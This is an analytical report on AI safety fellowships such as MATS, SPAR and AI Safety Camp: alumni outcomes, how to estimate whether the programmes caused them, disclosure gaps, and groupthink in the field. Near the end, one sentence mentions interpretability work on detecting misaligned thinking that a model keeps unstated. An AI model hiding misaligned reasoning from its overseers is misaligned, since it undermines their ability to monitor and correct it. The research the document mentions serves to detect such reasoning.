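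After MATS, Jesse Hoogland helped organise two conferences on how AI systems develop during training. The conferences led to a research agenda, and he now runs Timaeus, an organisation that pursues it. Other alumni founded or co-founded Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem, Workshop Labs and Cadenza Labs. One of the 18 people who answered the follow-up to the 2024 extension had co-founded Decode Research.

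MATS counts people rather than organisations in its figure of around 10%, so alumni who founded an organisation together are each counted. It says the figure covers only active start-ups. Some founders have since moved on. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi co-founded PRISM Eval, which built a system for testing models automatically, and is now starting another company. Thomas Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts.

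Alumni have also begun to train and fund newcomers. Hobbhahn has been a MATS mentor. Nina Panickssery, who joined Anthropic after the summer 2023 cohort, has mentored for MATS and SPAR. Larsen is a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which used to fund many MATS extensions, and ERA lists an alumna at Coefficient Giving. A newcomer who impresses one of these people may get a mentor, a reference and a grant from roughly the same circle.

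The largest sum went to Kairos, which runs SPAR. In the second half of 2026, *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* announced two years of funding from Coefficient Giving. Kairos had recently reviewed its programmes and found around 80 past participants who had since taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. An AI agent searched for what past participants were doing, and staff checked each case and left out employers they didn't consider committed enough to the mission.

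Kairos calls the figure conservative, and it probably is, because an automated search will miss people. But Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for. SPAR alone took about 300 people in one round in 2025, so the success rate is presumably well below that of MATS, though the comparison is unfair because many SPAR participants are students who weren't looking for a full-time job.

Besides the 80 jobs, the case for the grant includes how quickly participants start having an impact. Kairos used to think that its most promising participants took one to three years, and now thinks they take five to nine months. For SPAR, "most promising" might mean the top tenth. Kairos attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs to work on AI safety. This is good for a funder who expects powerful AI soon, but riskier for the people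 themselves. A student who drops out and then can't find a post is worse off than the three unemployed MATS fellows, most of whom will have had at least one degree.

With the new money, Kairos plans to grow from 12 staff to 18 by the end of the year and to start an incubator for new organisations. It is also building Talent Commons, a shared database where programmes can list promising participants for employers. Participants will be able to see their own profiles and opt out. If employers use it, a good fellow at a small programme may no longer need a well-known mentor to be noticed, though a lukewarm entry could count against someone in more than one application.

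### Alumni at AI companies

MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta among its alumni's employers. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many alumni work on these companies' safety teams. In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. Two more gave that answer in September, too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, although one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety.

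Clay gave a higher estimate, with 4.5% of his alumni, or around 30 people, working at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may work on policy or security, which not everyone would call capabilities work. By his figures, about 18 times as many alumni work in AI safety. Most of the disagreement is therefore about alumni on the companies' safety teams, whom the programmes already count as successes.

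In 2023, MATS already counted alumni joining Anthropic among its achievements. Kidd has argued for working there. He believes commercial pressure makes very powerful AI hard to stop, and if someone is going to build it, he wants at least one company to offer a model that is safer and nearly as good, because regulators and insurers could then press the others to match it. He still called the current race between the companies very reckless.

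He also thinks some research needs the strongest models, such as work on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Much interpretability research doesn't need them, and MATS fellows do it on openly available models. On this reasoning, the case for joining a company depends a good deal on what the person studies.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that people concerned about safety have sped up AI development from inside the companies. The essay describes itself as a countercase, not a balanced analysis. It blames these people for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models quickly under the guise of safety, and then for founding a "safety-first" rival that competed on capabilities. It argues that each step shortened the time available so much that nothing they did later could make up for it. The essay is about senior people who set the companies' direction,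 and a junior researcher two years out of a fellowship has far less influence. But respected safety teams may help the companies recruit and reassure the public, and junior staff contribute to that too.

Kidd concedes part of this. "All safety work is capabilities work," he told The Cognitive Revolution. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers developed it to steer models, but it also made the models useful enough to sell. He was undecided about whether that work had sped up AI unnecessarily, but thought that someone else would soon have done it anyway. Critics who think it would have taken others much longer, or that even a year's delay would have been valuable, will judge a job on a company's safety team much more harshly.

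Readers of Kairos's announcement had a similar argument. The organiser of a university group wrote that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety. A critic asked readers to imagine a field with nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. If that field had 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, adding ten of each would increase the number of safety researchers by 10% and the number of capabilities researchers by only about 1%. That seems worthwhile if the world mainly needs more safety research, but the critic suspected that political action might matter more. In that case, the ten extra safety researchers could do little good, or even help the companies move faster.

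The critic wanted programmes to encourage people to leave a company if they came to think their work was making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of this. Pay makes leaving harder. Kidd estimated that a junior engineer at a frontier company might earn around $350,000 a year, with safety work paying no less, and that FAR.AI paid its research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000. A fellowship could at least publish separate figures for alumni on company safety teams, in other company jobs and outside the companies, so that donors who disagree about Anthropic could decide which groups to count.

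## How much of this the programmes caused

MATS could truthfully report that about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety even if all of them would have found similar jobs without it. A placement enlarges the field only if the person would not have entered it anyway and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. Alumni surveys give some evidence about what people would have done without a programme, but none about whom their employers would have hired instead.

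### From placements to net growth

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people and turns down another 100 who were almost as good. Two years later, 80 of the fellows and 60 of those it turned down work in AI safety. About 60 of the fellows would probably have done so without the fellowship, so it accounts for the other 20. If half of those 20 took jobs that equally good people would have filled, the field has gained 10 people rather than 80.

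*net gain = fellows × (share of fellows who enter − share of near-misses who enter) × (1 − share who displace an equal)*

At Ryan Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional MATS fellow, 100 fellows would cost $4.08 million. If 80 of them were placed, but only 10 of those would not otherwise have entered the field, the cost would be $51,000 per placement and $408,000 per person added to the field. A funder might still think $408,000 a good price for a whole career. But a cheap programme that places far fewer people could easily cost less per person added, if most of them would never have entered the field without it.

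The amount of displacement depends on what limits hiring. Employers told MATS that there are too few senior researchers to supervise new people, and displacement is probably high where that is the constraint. Founders can instead create jobs for other people. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme, and Apollo has since hired several people who came through AI Safety Camp. Displacement can also be partial, because the employer gains something if an alumnus is somewhat better than the runner-up or starts three months sooner.

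### What the programmes publish

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them in 2026. They included MATS, SPAR, Talos, Horizon, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to find their claims about results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
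| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |

Thomas-Walters acknowledged that small programmes with no spare staff can hardly run elaborate studies. But she pointed out that they all score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each programme already has most of what it needs to compare the people it accepted with those it rejected.

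Some of the most impressive figures were the least explained. LASR Labs, a research programme that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos reported 70% in a donation appeal and, unlike LASR, gave the numbers, 58 of 83. Neither had published an impact report. BlueDot said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term or say how many graduates it had counted.

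BlueDot had been more careful a few years earlier. Of 342 people who took its 2022 alignment course, 18 were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have entered it without the course. So 31% of the class entered the field, but at most 6% clearly changed direction. The course may well have helped the 85 who were already interested to find work sooner. Any programme could make the same check by asking applicants about their plans before admitting them.

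ARENA's report on a five-week course relies mainly on a survey taken on the last day. The last day is a good time to ask people what they have learned, but too early to find out whether they got jobs.

In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS didn't report the two answers separately, and someone could answer "possibly" about a paper they would almost certainly have written anyway. An analysis of the 2025 survey by MATS warns that alumni's opinions about what the programme caused are not a controlled estimate.

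In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters thought this might be the most significant finding in the report, because people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. If so, MATS may be good at choosing future researchers and wrongly credit itself with producing them. But people may also be willing to work unpaid because they badly need a mentor and can't find one elsewhere. The 30% figure shows that money didn't attract these alumni, but it doesn't show whether they would have entered the field without MATS.

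### AI Safety Camp's outside assessment

AI Safety Camp has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. Yet Thomas-Walters found that it was the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least favourable estimate.

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (January 2024) examined the publications of 101 attendees of three online camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had since published something unrelated to their camp project. Arb then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, looked for signs of a career change among the rest, and found eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly moved towards AI safety after the camp.

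A survey gave a wider range. Four of 24 respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they had already chosen. If it was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply, the rate is four in 249, or 1.6%. Arb settled on 5–10% and gave this range a 70% chance of being right.

For 100 participants, these rates imply a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. The camp quoted the middle range when it appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. At a rate of 1.6%, the same budgets would imply about $37,000 to $187,000 per new researcher. Even the top of that range is less than half the $408,000 in the invented example, but the comparison is loose because the camp's estimates don't account for displacement.

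The outside assessment was not fully independent. Both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and one of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as an example of the kind of researcher the camp produces. Sam Holton did the investigation independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many he found. His estimate has no comparison group, and many people early in their careers publish a first paper within a few years without attending such a camp.

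Adding up such estimates across programmes would also count some people more than once. One alumnus said in the discussion that they had left a job, joined the camp, taken an introductory course at the same time and then attended MATS twice, so three programmes could reasonably claim credit for this person. Respondents to the camp's survey also mentioned Apollo as something they had gone on to do with people they met at the camp, although its founder credits MATS. Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding their results together would count Apollo twice.

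### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses, wrote in 2024 that organisers would never know which steps people took because of a course, since they came already interested. People who applied and narrowly failed to get in offer a way round this problem, because they were interested too. A programme can compare them with its fellows in five steps:

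1. Choose an outcome before looking at any results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Take the application scores from past rounds and find the cutoff in each.
3. Select the people just above and just below it.
4. Look up what all of them are doing now, with the same search for both groups, preferably carried out by someone who doesn't know who was admitted.
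5. Compare the share of each group in the field.

Fellows are usually still slightly better on average than near-misses, so comparing the two groups slightly overstates the programme's effect. A regression discontinuity design corrects for this by using the applicants' scores. The analyst plots the outcome against the score, fits one line to people below the cutoff and another to people above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff.

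In a hypothetical example with a cutoff score of 70, the chance of entering the field rises steadily from 50% to 60% among rejected applicants who scored between 60 and 70, and from 80% to 90% among fellows who scored between 70 and 80. If the scores are evenly spread, 85% of fellows and 55% of rejected applicants enter the field, a difference of 30 points. At the cutoff, the chance jumps from 60% to 80%, so the fellowship's effect is 20 points. The other 10 points arise because people with higher scores are more likely to enter the field anyway. This method works only if nothing else changes at the cutoff. If reviewers add a few points for favourites who would otherwise fail, applicants just above the cutoff are no longer comparable with those just below it.

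*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this method on a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000, comparing the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. The method suited this programme well because every winner had a higher score than every loser.

| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
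| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant. Applicants in neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list didn't differ significantly in their later success at winning grants, which suggests the grant itself caused the difference.

Yet winners just above the cutoff did not have measurably more publications or citations than applicants just below it. The grant helped people's careers without measurably improving their research, perhaps because it impressed later reviewers. A fellowship could have the same effect. Applicants who narrowly miss one might get fewer jobs simply because their CVs lack a well-known name. The fellowship would then have done more to change who got the jobs than to enlarge the field.

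Narrowly missing a grant also discouraged people from applying for later ones. If the narrow losers had applied for mid-career grants as often as the winners, with the same success rate per application, nearly 15% of them would have won one instead of 10%. People who narrowly miss a fellowship may likewise give up on AI safety because they were rejected. If so, some of the measured benefit to fellows is really harm to the people turned away. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort.

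The benefit of a grant can be much smaller in other programmes. The replication study *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won an early grant later won another, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point difference therefore came from existing differences between winners and other applicants. A fellowship that compares its alumni with applicants in general risks mistaking such differences for its own effect.

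Most of these funders, like MATS, had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to identify the borderline cases less directly. At MATS, mentors' rankings could identify them, because each stream has a last person chosen and a first person left out, as each Dutch committee did. But some of those left out will have joined another stream or another fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that more than a fifth of fellows had done at least one other programme. Comparing fellows with those who narrowly missed out therefore measures what one fellowship adds while the others exist, which could be much less than what would be lost if they all closed.

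### Why programmes would have to pool their data

Small cohorts make all of this difficult. The number of people needed in each group of a plain comparison is

*n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups who enter the field and p̄ is the average of the two. The constants give a study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of that size four times in five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 80% from 60% takes about 82 people per group. Telling 80% from 70% takes about 293, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number.

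| Programme | Fellows per round | Rounds to tell 80% from 60% | Rounds to tell 80% from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 120 | 1 | 3 |
| ARENA | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| LASR Labs | 14 | 6 | 21 |

The table assumes that each programme can find as many near-misses as fellows. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and had a waiting list of about 63, which gives roughly the same statistical power as two groups of 83. One MATS round might therefore be just large enough to detect a 20-point difference, provided that few people on the waiting list later got in and nearly everyone could be traced. But this would compare near-misses with all the fellows, including outstanding ones. Limiting the study to borderline fellows would take more rounds.

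A regression discontinuity design needs even more people, often several times as many, because it has to estimate two lines as well as the gap between them. The replication study had 1,699 applicants near the funding line, and its two-point difference still wasn't statistically significant. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes that programmes pool their data, although a pooled result can't show which programmes work. A small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that a programme is useless, because it may have had too few people to detect a worthwhile effect.

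Pooling applicants' data would require some care with privacy, because they gave their details for an admission decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes either ask past applicants for fresh consent or document an assessment that they have a legitimate interest in using the data, and that the analysis leave out names. Future application forms could include a tick box for consent to this research. Kairos's planned database, Talent Commons, could provide much of the infrastructure.

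The scores need checking too. A reader who had hired technical staff in industry described a panel whose members marked quite different qualities under the same heading. Programmes can look for this by comparing the marks on applications that two people scored.

### Speed, exceptional people and screening

Kidd replied to the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and that the programme doesn't need to be the only reason they are hired. He argued that a job at METR or Apollo pays more and is more prestigious than a fellowship, so people who take a place at MATS presumably have no such offer yet. In the discussion of the camp's assessment, he had described the realistic alternative as getting a grant, moving to a research hub and hoping a mentor answers emails. Many people in that position would reach the field eventually, but perhaps a year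 later.

The value of bringing someone in a year early, compared with recruiting someone who would never have come, depends on how long the work will matter. If each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's, a discount rate used in the same discussion, a recruit who works for ten years adds about 4.5 years of work at today's value. Someone who starts a year early adds one year, assuming they would have stopped at the same date either way. If only the next three years matter, the recruit adds about 2.4 years and the early starter still adds one. Kidd's argument is much stronger for people who expect very powerful AI soon.

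The survey evidence that programmes speed people up is modest. In 2024, 10% of MATS alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easier to study than conversion, because outsiders can see how long someone takes to find a first job, and programmes can also measure this for applicants who narrowly missed a place. Her own 18-month outcome needs a second follow-up, because such an applicant who found a job in month 20 would count as lost to the field at 18 months, even though the fellowship had saved a similar fellow only a few months.

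Several readers objected that comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff misses the people who matter most. One, who had rated hundreds of candidates for the bootcamp organiser ML4Good, thought that the top three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. The 15th-ranked applicant hardly differs from the 16th, but the bootcamp exists mostly for the top three, and nobody comparable to them gets rejected.

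Thomas-Walters thinks this argument supports the opposite conclusion. The strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may change the careers of its borderline fellows most. She accepts that her design can't measure the average effect on a cohort. A funder can use it to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not necessarily to decide whether the programme should exist.

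Her reply is plausible but not conclusive. If one exceptional researcher is worth 50 ordinary ones, raising that person's chance of entering the field from 95% to 97% is worth as much as adding one ordinary researcher. Raising a borderline fellow's chance from 60% to 80% is worth only a fifth as much. But organisers may not know who the exceptional people are. Even experienced researchers often misjudge newcomers' promise, so some exceptional people may be close to the cutoff, though the ML4Good reader had never seen anyone admitted from the bottom tenth end up in the top tenth.

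Screening could also be valuable even if a fellowship taught people nothing, because it could save employers weeks of reading applications. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations gave their views on hiring, and several recommended BlueDot's courses, Talos, MATS and the GovAI, ERA and Pivotal fellowships as preparation. Their recommendations don't show whether they value what fellows learn or the screening they have passed.

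Thomas-Walters agreed that this screening was a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. She would count it as a separate benefit, since a placement figure doesn't show whether a programme made the search cheaper or added a researcher. But if employers come to expect a fellowship on every CV, good people without one will find it harder to enter the field, and employers won't see this effect.

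### Evaluations that funders keep private

Kidd also disputed the audit's suggestion that richer programmes disclose less. He thought AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had little reason to do so. Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS without publishing them, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He doubted that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better, because judging a safety programme requires views on which research reduces the danger. Counting papers won't resolve the field's continuing disagreement about whether training models on human feedback has helped or harmed safety.

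This is a good reason to involve people who know the field, but it hardly justifies keeping the results private. Applicants, other donors and rival programmes can't learn from an evaluation they haven't seen, and nobody outside can check whether it had a comparison group. Coefficient Giving also has some incentive to conclude that its past grants were wise. One critic added that choosing grants and measuring their effects take different skills, which is why the charity evaluator GiveWell relies on specialists for the measurements. Kidd said he would prefer a capable independent team if one could be found, and would pay for a "GiveWell for AI safety" himself if he had no conflict of interest.

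### Whether to admit some fellows by lot

A reader with experience of global health wanted to go further than Thomas-Walters. They distrusted studies of past data because a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if it liked the result. They proposed that MATS select one round by lottery from its best applicants and follow everyone in the lottery for three to five years. Because only chance would decide which of these applicants got in, comparing the two groups could show whether MATS helps people get jobs at all, get better jobs, or choose safety over capabilities work.

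Kidd's main objection was about mentors, who volunteer their time. The best of them want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Strong mentors are also much scarcer than strong fellows. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks that even slightly worse matches in one cohort could do harm. The new organisations and leading research that he most wants from MATS also take 6 to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time to wait.

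Others worried that a lottery would be unfair, because the best applicant could lose a place by bad luck at a critical point in their career. A supporter of lotteries replied that rankings among strong applicants are mostly noise anyway, so an openly announced draw might be fairer than pretending the rankings are meaningful. The programme could also give applicants who lost the draw a certificate stating that they had qualified for it.

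A smaller lottery would avoid most of these problems. Mentors could first choose the people they most want, then name two acceptable candidates for each remaining place and let the lottery pick between them. If MATS filled 40 of its 120 places this way, two rounds would produce about 80 people in each group, nearly enough to detect a 20-point difference. Mentors would only take people they had approved, and the strongest applicants would be sure of a place.

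Thomas-Walters's design disrupts a programme even less, because it studies past rounds. She told Kidd that his sense of urgency was a reason to prefer it, since it would not change any admissions or make any cohort worse. Publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data would address much of the worry about selective reporting.

### What has followed the audit

ML4Good responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had used only in a funding application. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps began. It has no comparison group yet but aims to include one for its next cohort.

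ML4Good is unusually well placed to compare its participants with people it interviewed but didn't admit. It runs around 12 bootcamps a year, and each typically interviews about 40 people and admits about 20, which gives about 240 people in each group over a year. A single bootcamp would be far too small for a useful comparison. But if 20% of participants and 10% of the others went on to work in AI safety, about 200 people per group, or ten bootcamps, would be enough to detect the difference.

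MATS is working on a new impact analysis, and Kidd asked which data people would find useful. Coefficient Giving says it is considering a project to set clearer standards for how the career programmes it funds track their results. Thomas-Walters has offered to help design a study, but no programme seems to have announced one that uses the applicants it narrowly rejected in the past.

Displacement has had even less attention. The closest thing to evidence that Thomas-Walters found was a note on headhunting by 80,000 Hours, which said it had counted 15 cases where an organisation hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering. She is considering studying how long vacancies stay open, how often employers advertise them again and why searches fail. A programme could start more simply by asking each employer that hires one of its alumni who else was in the final group and what the employer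 would have done if the alumnus had never applied.

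## Shared beliefs, shared funders and the risk of groupthink

Fellowships pass on beliefs as well as skills. A newcomer may learn what to worry about from a mentor, discuss it over dinner with people who have read the same essays, and then apply for a grant from someone who went through the same programme. This saves time if the shared beliefs are right, but if they are wrong, the programmes spread the mistake among people who are badly placed to notice it. Critics call this danger groupthink, though they use the word for several different things.

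### What groupthink means

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He used it for cases where members of a close group want agreement so badly that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers supported although some had private doubts. Janis described symptoms such as overconfidence, pressure on dissenters and members keeping their doubts to themselves. He thought close groups were most at risk when they had little contact with outsiders, worked under stress and had a leader who made a preference clear.

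Later tests supported only part of this. In an experiment that Matie Flowers published in 1977, teams whose leader encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader announced a preference. The members' closeness made no clear difference. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) asked judges to rate historical accounts of government decisions, including Janis's cases. The ratings mostly matched Janis's view of which groups had shown the symptoms, but poor organisation and procedure, rather than closeness, predicted those symptoms. Fellowship organisers should therefore probably worry less about friendships between fellows than about how meetings run and who speaks first.

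People may also agree because the evidence is strong, as doctors do about smoking and lung cancer. Or they may defer to someone who knows more. That is usually sensible for a newcomer, but it makes the agreement look better supported than it is. Suppose eleven people each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If ten of them adopt the eleventh person's answer, all eleven will agree, but they will be right only 70% of the time. The ten who deferred have not suppressed any doubts, so this isn't groupthink in Janis's sense, but a funder would still be wrong to count the eleven answers as independent expert opinions.

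These kinds of agreement look much the same from outside. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether members have changed their minds when the evidence went against them, and what happened to those who disagreed.

### How honest researchers can settle on the wrong answer

A group can also go wrong when everyone in it is honest and under no pressure. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

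In his opening example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment they think is better, and only those who use the new one produce any evidence about it. The new treatment really is better, but the two researchers who try it, C and D, both get slightly discouraging results. Such a result has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Someone who starts with a belief *p* that the new treatment is better, and then sees both results, should move to

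*0.16p ÷ (0.16p + 0.36(1 − p))*

where 0.16 is 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.36 is 0.6 × 0.6. The table also works out what each researcher would believe after seeing only their own results.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
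| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share everything, all four beliefs fall below 0.5. All four then use the old treatment, so no further evidence about the new one arrives and they never return to it, even though it is better. The two discouraging results in a row that lead to this have a 16% chance. If D never hears about C's result, D's belief stays at 0.56 and D tries the new treatment again. One favourable result, which has a 60% chance, would raise D's belief back to 0.66.

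Zollman then simulated groups of 3 to 10 researchers, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results, while in another everyone saw everyone's results. The ring found the better option more often but took longer. Across all possible arrangements of six researchers, success rates were between 80% and 90%, and the average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Zollman warns against taking the exact rates seriously, because they depend on the payoffs he chose. The fully connected group was less reliable because unlucky results reach more people in a connected group. After disappointing results, four times as many people changed their minds in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group of six.

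All this applies only when the new option is better. When the old one is better, every group ends up using it, and more contact only makes this happen sooner.

For *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with different parameter values, and the advantage of limited contact mostly disappeared. Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 0.5 and the better one 0.501. In a batch of 1,000 patients, that is a difference of one expected cure, while chance alone moves the count by 15 or more about a third of the time. Limited contact helps only when the options are about this hard to tell apart, there are few researchers and each batch of evidence is small; otherwise it only slows learning. In their 2016 preprint, Rosenstock and colleagues called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation".

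AI safety meets some of those conditions. Nobody can directly measure how much a research agenda reduces the risk of extinction, so the feedback may be even noisier than in Zollman's example. But the field has a few thousand researchers, and they would duplicate a lot of work if they hid results from one another. Zollman's later finding about variety is more useful here. Groups also did better when some members started with strong opinions that were hard to shift, because those members kept testing an option that others had dropped. A few stubborn researchers may therefore help a field even if most of them turn out to be wrong.

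None of these researchers cares about fitting in. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) adds that motive, so each researcher prefers to do what the neighbours do, other things being equal. Conformity generally made the group less likely to agree on the truth, and sometimes left it permanently split. But *Social structure and the effects of conformity* (Zollman, 2010) found that conformity can make people more reliable in some settings. That is plausible for someone who has little evidence and well-informed neighbours, as many new fellows do.

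### Money, marriages and forums

Much of the evidence for groupthink in AI safety concerns funding. Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three-quarters of the large donors' money in 2025, according to estimates in the funders' digest. A researcher who doubts a popular agenda therefore often depends on the same funder as the people who work on it.

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million to global health and development. He argues that the money mainly supports a self-selecting community of researchers and activists. He also thinks AI safety doesn't count as a neglected problem by effective altruists' own standard, now that Anthropic has gone public at around $1.5 trillion.

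That valuation is a poor measure of neglect, because investors were buying shares in a company that sells AI. The $4.5 billion that Coefficient Giving has promised to GiveWell's recommendations is also hard to reconcile with the idea that it cares only about its own circle. Davis's figures do show how much one organisation's opinion about AI matters. If its staff are wrong about which work helps, hundreds of millions of dollars will go to the wrong work before anyone else can correct the mistake.

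Personal ties also link organisations that are supposed to judge each other. METR, which evaluates frontier models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. That centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, and the article reports no case of a relationship changing a grant or evaluation.

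Academics are often just as close. They marry each other so often that they have a name, the two-body problem, for a couple's difficulty in finding jobs at the same university. But they usually have more independent judges. A historian whose department dislikes her work can send it to a journal whose editors have never met her, or apply for a grant from a public agency with conflict-of-interest rules for reviewers.

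AI safety researchers have fewer such alternatives, partly because many publish first on their own forums. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, people have to earn the trust of existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. This keeps the discussion well informed but makes it easy to mistake agreement among members for agreement among experts. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers from the AI safety community ignore mainstream conferences and "rediscover" existing methods. The complaint is less fair to some recent fellows, since half of the 2025 survey's respondents from MATS's fourth and fifth cohorts had a paper at a leading conference.

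### Fashions in research

Natural language researchers had in mind mechanistic interpretability, a method for studying how the parts of a neural network produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

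Garg looked for such fashions by labelling the projects in four fellowships by research theme, and describes each project as a bet on where to train the next researchers. These counts need careful interpretation because one mentor may offer similar projects in two programmes, and a theme can be common because many applicants want it, because organisers favour it or because it works. MATS seems to have slightly countered the fashion for interpretability when it chose mentors for winter 2024–25. It accepted a smaller share of the prospective mentors working on interpretability than of those working on evaluations or oversight, though the interpretability mentors then received somewhat more than their share of the fellows.

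Two of the leading teams have since changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind said they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems on which they could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now focuses on work likely to help within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. One reason was that a new Claude model was much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

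The people with the most invested in the old aim gave it up in public and explained why, which groups suffering from groupthink don't usually do. But the reversals also show how crowding can do harm, since a fellow who spent a year learning to reverse-engineer models may now find that the best-known employers want something else. And if everyone follows the two teams, the field could end up like Zollman's four researchers, with nobody left to find out whether the disappointing results were bad luck.

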